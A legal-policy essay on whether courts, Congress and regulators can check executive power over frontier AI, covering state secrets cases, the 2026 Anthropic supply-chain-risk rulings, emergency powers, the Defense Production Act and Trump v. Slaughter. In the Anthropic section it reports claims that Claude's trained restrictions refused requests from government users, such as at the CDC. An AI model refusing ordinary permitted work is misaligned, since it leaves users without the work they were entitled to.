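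Two decisions of March 2022 strengthened the government's position. In one, Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland, where the agency had held him. Journalists had reported on the Polish prison, and the European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that it existed. But the US government had never confirmed its location, and the Supreme Court held that the state secrets privilege still covered it. Newspaper reports about a secret AI programme might therefore help a claimant little unless an official confirmed them.

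In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of sending an informant into their mosques to record people because of their religion. A 1978 surveillance law requires judges to examine secret material privately when they decide whether certain surveillance was lawful, and the men argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide whether the privilege justified dismissing their claims, and it returned the case to the lower courts. In April 2026 it sent the case back again, more than 15 years after the men sued.

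### Khaled El-Masri in two courts

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, was on holiday when Macedonian border guards detained him on 31 December 2003. They seem to have confused him with a terrorism suspect with a similar name. Macedonian agents kept him in a hotel in Skopje for 23 days and then handed him to a CIA team, which beat him and flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. After realising its mistake, the agency left him on a road in Albania in May 2004.

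El-Masri sued the CIA's former director, George Tenet, in Virginia in 2005. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in March 2007, even though the press had covered the case in detail and the US government had admitted in general terms that it secretly moved suspects between countries. The court reasoned that he would have to prove who had ordered and carried out his detention, and that the defendants could answer only by disclosing how the CIA staffed and supervised such operations. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, so no American court ever decided whether his account was true.

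The European Court of Human Rights did hear El-Masri's case. It could not try the United States, which has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so he brought his claim against Macedonia. The judges had flight records, the findings of a German criminal investigation and a Council of Europe inquiry, and a former Macedonian minister's statement confirming the handover. El-Masri's account was consistent and the evidence supported it, so the judges expected Macedonia to explain what had happened. When it gave no convincing explanation, they drew their own conclusions. In December 2012 they ruled unanimously that Macedonia was responsible for his torture at Skopje airport, and for his detention in Afghanistan because it had handed him over knowing the risk. They awarded him €60,000, and Macedonia apologised in 2018.

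El-Masri lost in Virginia largely because the government kept evidence secret, whereas the Strasbourg court counted a state's silence against it. The Strasbourg judges also had no duty to protect American intelligence methods. But El-Masri won only against the weaker partner in the operation, nearly nine years after his arrest, and the court could do nothing to the CIA. Such a court might similarly hold a state that had accepted its authority responsible for helping a powerful ally misuse AI, while the ally escaped. Suing an international AGI project directly would be harder still, because most international organisations are immune from suit in national courts.

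### When judges defer

The US government often cites *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) when it asks judges to accept its view of a security risk. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington state after the navy refused him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions and past drinking. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that an employment board could not review the reasons for the refusal. A clearance depends on a prediction about how someone will behave, which the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to judge. It added that courts should hesitate to interfere in military and national security affairs unless Congress has specifically told them to. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims, so judicial deference has limits even for an intelligence agency.

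Judges have good reasons to defer to the executive. They see one dispute at a time and may not know why a harmless-looking detail matters to an enemy who already has the rest of the picture. If they wrongly order the disclosure of a secret, no appeal can make it secret again. A president has to answer to voters for a decision that leaves the country badly defended, but voters cannot remove judges, who hold office for life. A supplier also should not be able to use a lawsuit to keep its product in a weapon system that commanders no longer trust.

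These points apply best to forecasts and operational choices, such as which model the army should buy. They are much weaker for questions that courts routinely decide, such as what a statute means, whether officials followed the required steps, or whether they punished somebody for criticising them.

### Two rulings on one company

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would select and attack targets by itself. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), ordered officials to include a right to "any lawful use" in all AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which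 would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth issued formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic filed in both on 9 March.

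| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Court | One district judge, Rita Lin | Three appeal judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which began as a 2010 law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
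| Safeguards | Written finding, and an explanation to Congress | Written finding, and notice to the supplier, which urgency can delay |
| Free speech claim | Upheld: officials retaliated against criticism | Rejected: officials acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin gave her reasons in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), where she called the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model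 once the military had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before use. In his next statement, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The government then argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but found no basis for thinking that a company that had stated its terms openly would resort to secret sabotage. Officials' conduct also contradicted their claims. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. From April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. The government had no legal defence for Hegseth's ban on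 contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

The statute also gave Congress an oversight role, which it did not use. Hegseth had to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices without that discussion. Congress asked for nothing further, and the omission came to light through the company's lawsuit.

Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his own powers, and her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

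A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk. He stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about using Claude in a military operation abroad, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

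Lin had considered some of the same events and given them much less weight. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to the use in question. Her strongest technical point was that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model once it is installed. The majority answered that, even if this is so, the military will need new versions, and the company shapes how each of them behaves.

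Katsas read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilfully controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a supplier could meet the definition without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean.

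The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a term he considered essential. That is plausible, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. Lin answered a similar argument by pointing out that the restrictions had also existed for years, during which the Pentagon praised the product and gave the company a high-level security clearance. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the quarrel reached the press, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. Lin's explanation accounts for more of the evidence, particularly the ban's extension to agencies with no military role, though the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing that broader ban.

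The judges also disagreed about whether urgency justified acting first and giving notice afterwards. On 18 August, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin followed that decision. The majority in Anthropic's case held that the need to act quickly justified later notice. It added that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its objections and Hegseth had rejected them.

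The courts' treatment of risk shows most clearly how much deference each gave. The D.C. Circuit majority said that national security assessments called for "more deference", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. The court had been similarly deferential in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable"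 and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Nobody can fully predict how a frontier model will behave. If that unpredictability is enough to justify deference, judges will defer to the government on almost every security decision about frontier AI, and an official's fear about a particular supplier will be nearly impossible to disprove. Lin avoided this problem by asking what made Anthropic more dangerous than its competitors, and the government could point only to trust.

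Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's ruling on what Congress had meant, so she did not need to second-guess the military. In her view, a word that follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" refers to deliberate, deceptive subversion, not to a contractor enforcing published terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The split did not follow party lines, since Henderson, Katsas and Rao are all Republican appointees. Henderson's approach may be the most useful one for future AI cases, because judges can interpret a statute without access to secrets or skill in forecasting what a model will do.

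On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the petition to be granted by the court, which had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott.

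### Who gets into court

Anthropic had nearly every advantage a claimant could have. Trump and Hegseth had announced the injury on social media, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue, so standing was easy to prove. It could afford two lawsuits at once. The government filed its entire record in California publicly, so the state secrets privilege did not block the case. Lin issued a preliminary order on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued, which shows that a court can act quickly when the facts are public.

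Neither court had to decide whether the military could lawfully use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, because the company's contract terms had prohibited it. Under a clause that allows any lawful use, only the law would restrain the Pentagon, and the people with most reason to sue would be those under surveillance. Under *Clapper*, they would lack standing unless they could prove they were being watched, and even with proof, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege under *Reynolds*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the National Security Agency's interception of internet traffic in 2015. An appeals court agreed that it had enough evidence of interception to go to trial, but dismissed the case in 2021 because of the privilege. If the government built AGI in its own laboratories, there might be no outside supplier with a reason to sue either.

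Congress could change some of this. In criminal trials, a 1980 law lets judges approve unclassified substitutes for secret evidence. If no fair substitute exists, the government may have to drop the charge, so the side that wants secrecy bears the disadvantage. Since 2008, members of Congress have proposed bills that would make judges in civil cases examine the evidence behind a claim of privilege, but none has become law.

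A court could also review secret AI activities in advance, without waiting for a claimant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has done this for surveillance since 1978. Its judges can read classified material, but for most of its history they heard only from the government, and they approved nearly every request. In October 2011, however, they ruled that part of the National Security Agency's collection of internet traffic was unconstitutional because it included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The agency had been collecting them for years before it told the court, and the public learned of the ruling only in August 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

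## What can a government do with frontier AI by declaring an emergency?

Judges are most inclined to defer to a president who says the country faces an emergency. But American law gives the president no general power to do whatever an emergency seems to require. Declaring one gives the president specific powers that Congress has written into statutes. GlyphSignal's *National Emergencies Act* counts 137 of these powers. Most, such as the power to call up military reservists, have little to do with AI.

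The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the most obvious law for an American president to use. It covers threats that come mainly from abroad, and it lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has "any interest". President Joe Biden used it in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. A president could also use it to stop an American laboratory from selling to foreign customers or taking money from a foreign fund, but IEEPA offers little control over purely domestic work. The Communications Act of 1934 goes further by letting a president who proclaims a threat of war take control of facilities for wire communication, with compensation for the owners. It is unclear whether those facilities include data centres.

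### Starting an emergency and ending one

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four emergencies, one declared in 1933, were still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president must publish each declaration, name the statutes it relies on, and renew it every year or let it lapse. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one. In return, Congress kept the right to end any emergency by a majority vote of both houses that the president could not veto.

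Congress lost that right because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa, but the House of Representatives voted to deport him under a law that allowed either house to overrule such decisions. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Votes to end an emergency were not presented to the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, a president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

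In 2019, after Congress refused President Donald Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared an emergency and took funds from military construction. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

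About 50 US national emergencies are now in force. Little (2025) puts the number at around 40 when Trump's second term began. Surf Wiki's *List of national emergencies in the United States* gives 51 for July 2025, but its totals of 90 declared and 42 expired imply 48. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) also lists one from April 1980 that no president seems to have renewed or ended. Presidents declared six of the listed emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to continue export controls because the statute authorizing them kept expiring.

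Trump has used emergency declarations for policies on energy, the border and trade. He has declared emergencies faster than any earlier president (Lonsdorf, 2025, *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president*). Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

### Taking over a laboratory

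Jackson wrote that warning in a case about steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. He did not rely on any particular statute. The owners sued, and on 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had exceeded his powers.

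Jackson's separate opinion set out what is now the standard test, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has done about the subject. The table applies his three categories to a president who orders the government to take over a private laboratory's computing and models.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Argument about the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest | The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services and facilities |
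| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | No statute mentions model weights, and the threat is too urgent to wait for one |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Congress once allowed the president to requisition property, and let that power expire |

Jackson put Truman's order in the lowest category because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and had rejected a general seizure power in 1947. A court might well distinguish between the laboratory's computing and its models. The government would have a fair claim to use the computing, which resembles the industrial capacity Congress had in mind. Copying and keeping the weights is closer to requisitioning property, a power that lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. But letting a power lapse is weaker evidence of opposition than voting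 it down, and judges might doubt that the Congress of 1953 had any view about software.

The president's lawyers could also cite a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. The section covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and an AI model does not fit that description easily.

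Truman returned the steel mills as soon as he lost in the Supreme Court. A government that seized an AI laboratory and lost in court could return the data centres, but nobody could be sure it had not kept a copy of the weights. It would also have had weeks to use them, perhaps to build a better model of its own.

### The Defense Production Act

A president would most likely use Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 against a laboratory, and it does not require a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I applies whenever the president thinks an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". For some uses, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential.

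In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes what the government can demand under Title I of the Act. It can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does routinely. It can also make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used that power since, so its limits are largely untested. With AI, an agency could claim first use of a developer's computing capacity and make ordinary customers wait. Title VII of the Act lets the government collect information. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, but that order has since been rescinded.

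Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable". He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger. Hegseth chose the label, so no court had to decide whether compelling Anthropic under the Act would have been lawful.

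Rozenshtein thinks the answer would have depended on whether Claude without the restrictions was the same product. The contract terms are separate from the model, so the government could argue that it wanted an existing product on new terms. The broad wording on allocation supports that argument. Anthropic could reply that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. An order to retrain the model to remove the limits Anthropic had built into it would be harder to defend, because it would demand something new and might violate the company's freedom of speech by making the company express values it rejects.

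Defying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. If a company quietly gives in to a threat, judges have no order to review and Congress has very little to investigate.

Congress has some leverage because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the Act to "extort American companies" would destroy bipartisan support for it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for months at a time. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026)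 and is part of a stopgap funding law that took effect in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). On 7 December, negotiators still had no deal on what would follow that law (Cohen, *BGOV Budget*, 2026).

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow the president to use its Title I powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The new limit would restrain the president only modestly, because a president can declare an emergency with a signature and Congress cannot easily end it.

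### The tariff ruling

The best recent evidence that courts can limit an emergency power is the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). On 1 February 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. On 2 April he cited a second emergency, the trade deficit, and announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs.

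IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. The Court answered that Congress grants the power to tax separately and explicitly, and that no president had read this law to include it in almost half a century. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. He wrote that emergency statutes are no exception, but only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. The doctrine would presumably cover a president's claim to control the country's leading AI laboratory.

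The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs 384 days after Trump announced the first of them. Two lower courts had ruled against him by the end of May 2025, but stays of both decisions kept the tariffs in force until the Supreme Court's ruling (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). By August 2026 the government had refunded $100 billion of the $166 billion it owed (ABC News, *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds*, 2026). Importers were still in court over refunds in November (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026).

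The Court left the declared emergencies in place. Trump dropped his tariffs on countries that supply oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared over Cuba, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. On the day of the ruling, he announced a new worldwide tariff under a different statute.

A president who seized an AI system might be harder to stop than one who imposed tariffs. Tariffs are taxes, on which the Constitution plainly favours Congress. IEEPA still allows a president to block, compel or prohibit many foreign transactions, so an order cutting off a laboratory's foreign customers would have much firmer support in the statute's text than the tariffs had. Importers also knew exactly what they had paid, and the government can refund money, but it cannot undo a year's use of a powerful model. To prevent that use, a court would have to suspend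 the order while the case continued, which the courts hearing the tariff cases did not do in practice.

### Emergency powers above the state

An international AGI project could face emergency orders from the United Nations Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, if the Council determines that there is a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its binding decisions override members' duties under other treaties. The Charter does not define a threat to peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2004, it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could in principle order an AGI project to stop training, or require all states to report their sales of advanced chips.

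An order of this kind needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. Two of those members, the United States and Britain, would be founders of Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", so either could protect the project with a veto. A veto can also keep old measures in place. The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 had no end date, so lifting them took a new resolution, which the United States and Britain could block. The main sanctions lasted until 2003. A president needs just over a third of one house of Congress to preserve an emergency, whereas a permanent member of the Council needs only its own vote to preserve a measure. The Council can avoid this problem by putting an expiry date in the original resolution.

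### When a state judges its own security

A host government could do more to a joint project than the Security Council could, and the treaty might allow it. Many treaties excuse a state from its obligations when its security is at stake. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgement to the state concerned.

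Panels of the World Trade Organization have disagreed. In 2019 one examined Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel decided for itself that an emergency existed, but gave Russia wide freedom to choose its response, and Russia won. In December 2022 other panels ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium that the government had justified on security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs.

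Suppose the treaty behind the Intelsat plan had a similar clause. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States. A president could announce that a rival was about to overtake the project, invoke the clause, and use the Defense Production Act to make the American contractor work only for the United States. If the treaty let the host judge whether the clause applied, the takeover might not breach it. If it did not, the other members could bring a case, but the United States would control the machines while they waited for a ruling.

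Even a weak legal argument would help the president, because officials, engineers and soldiers find it easier to refuse a plainly illegal order than one that a government lawyer has approved. American courts might not help the other members. They often refuse to enforce a treaty unless Congress has written it into domestic law, and they follow a later statute when it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

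The United States has put such exceptions into domestic law even where a treaty did not offer them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into members' factories, forbids states to attach reservations to its articles. In 1998 Congress nevertheless gave the president power to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The government had also cited security in 1988, when it denied the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly deplored the decision by 151 votes to two but could not change it, so it moved its debate to Geneva, which was easier than moving an AGI project's data centres would be.

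Leaving a security exception out of the treaty would remove the easiest excuse, though others would remain. International law sometimes accepts a plea of necessity when a state tries to avert a grave and imminent danger by breaking an obligation. Weapons treaties also tend to let members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify withdrawal, and North Korea used that clause in 2003. A notice period would at least give the other members of an AGI project time to move staff or switch off machines.

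Governments are unlikely to join a project so closely tied to their own defence without some exception of this kind. They could limit the damage by stating that the exception never applies to the project's data centres, weights or staff, and by requiring any member that withdraws to give up its access first. Forethought's kill switches and divided weights would give the other founders a way to resist during a legal dispute, but only if the host had not already disconnected the switches or copied the weights while the model was running. The host would also keep half the chips and many of the people who knew how to train a replacement.

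## Can a regulator of frontier AI be independent of the president?

Courts and congressional committees usually learn of an abuse after it has happened. A specialist regulator could test an AI model before its release and block the release if the model was dangerous. Whether such a regulator would restrain the president as well as the companies depends largely on whether the president can dismiss its leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the leaders of most American regulators.

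### From Myers to Slaughter

For-cause removal protection allows a president to dismiss an official only for reasons set out in law, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used it for commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which it created in 1914 to police unfair business practices. The FTC has five members with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress wanted expertise, continuity, and companies to trust that a ruling against them was not a favour to the president's friends. The minority members could also read the files and object in public.

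The Supreme Court had two lines of precedent on protecting officials from dismissal by the president. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it upheld President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster, although a statute required the Senate's consent. It reasoned that presidents cannot carry out the laws alone, so they must be able to remove those who do it for them. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed a conservative FTC commissioner without giving a cause. It described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and so outside the president's executive power. Congress then created dozens of agencies modeled on the FTC.

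The Court later narrowed that precedent by striking down protections against dismissal for the single directors of two agencies, in 2020 and 2021, but each time it left *Humphrey's Executor* standing, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be free to dismiss its members. A regulator of frontier AI would need much the same powers.

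### Accountable to whom?

Chief Justice John Roberts presented the ruling as a gain for accountability. Voters cannot dismiss a commissioner, so in his view someone they elected must be able to. He cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish. James Madison had described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials to the president, and from the president to the people. Roberts also denied that protected agencies were free of politics, arguing that officials who need not fear the president tend to defer to Congress instead.

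Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the president already had a good deal of influence over the FTC. He chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties, and the commission's priorities did change with each administration. The protection stopped him from dismissing commissioners merely because he disagreed with them. Without it, she argued, the other safeguards would be much weaker, because a president could cut short any fixed term and get round a rule on party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party. She thought Congress was better placed than judges to weigh responsiveness to voters against other constitutional values such as stability and impartiality.

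Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the combined power the ruling gave to presidents. He wrote that a business that had lost favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only for another to outlaw one of its long-standing practices. An AI company could be especially exposed, because it may also need defence contracts and export licences.

Roberts's chain of dependence works best for decisions that voters follow closely. Few voters would choose a president based on how one model's safety test was handled. A national AGI project would also create a conflict of interest that the FTC never had, because the president would direct the work and could dismiss whoever was supposed to regulate it. In an international project, no single government could normally dismiss the director. Congress faced a milder version of this problem with the Atomic Energy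 Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members had for-cause protection. Sotomayor listed that commission among the agencies now likely to lose their independence.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. They also held that the law protecting her from removal without cause was constitutional.

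Roberts, who wrote both opinions, based the exception on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders chose most of their directors. Hamilton had warned that even a "suspicion" of political manipulation would destroy confidence in such a bank. Roberts concluded that the founders meant to keep monetary policy away from politicians and that the Federal Reserve continues that arrangement.

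Supporters of an independent AI regulator could borrow Hamilton's argument, since nobody would trust a safety test that seemed to depend on a company's standing with the president. But they would probably need a precedent from the founding era too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the general rule, and the Supreme Court may look for similar historical support before it allows another. The closest early body that dealt with new technology was probably the patent board of 1790, but the president could dismiss all three of its members, who were the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general.

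Having the Federal Reserve itself regulate frontier AI would be no easier. In a footnote, Roberts declined to endorse giving it new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

The history behind the exception is disputed. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the two early banks were profit-seeking corporations with no responsibility for monetary policy. If so, the Federal Reserve's link to the founding is weak, and it is hard to see why that link should protect it and no other regulator. Sotomayor made a similar objection. This argument might help an AI regulator one day, but it could equally persuade a later Court to drop the exception.

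Even the Federal Reserve's protection has a gap, because the Court did not fully define "cause." Roberts wrote that it must show real unfitness and not just a wish for a more agreeable replacement. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) warns that a president might find a trivial fault, hold a hearing run by loyalists and get that replacement anyway. The head of an AI regulator would be an easy target, because many people with the right expertise have worked for AI companies or owned shares in them.

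### Three bills and one department

Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last column of the table is an inference from the ruling in *Slaughter*.

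| Proposal | Main controls | How a president could use or weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Block a critic's model or pass an ally's, with few fixed standards for a court to apply |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Hold up a company by leaving its application undecided |
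| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the growth of capabilities, liability for harm to third parties | Slow one company down, or ignore what the evaluators find |

The head of any of these regulators would report to the secretary of commerce, whom the president can fire at will. Congress could add a clause to the final text protecting the head from being fired without cause, but courts would probably strike it down, because stopping a private company from releasing its product is plainly an executive act. In practice, the president would then hold the power to block a model, even if another official signed the order.

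The regulator's technical staff might be safer from dismissal. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, and an 1886 precedent allows it in some cases. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, noted that the majority made no exception for the civil service (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the majority's reasoning covers civil servants, a president could dismiss the regulator's evaluators as well as its head.

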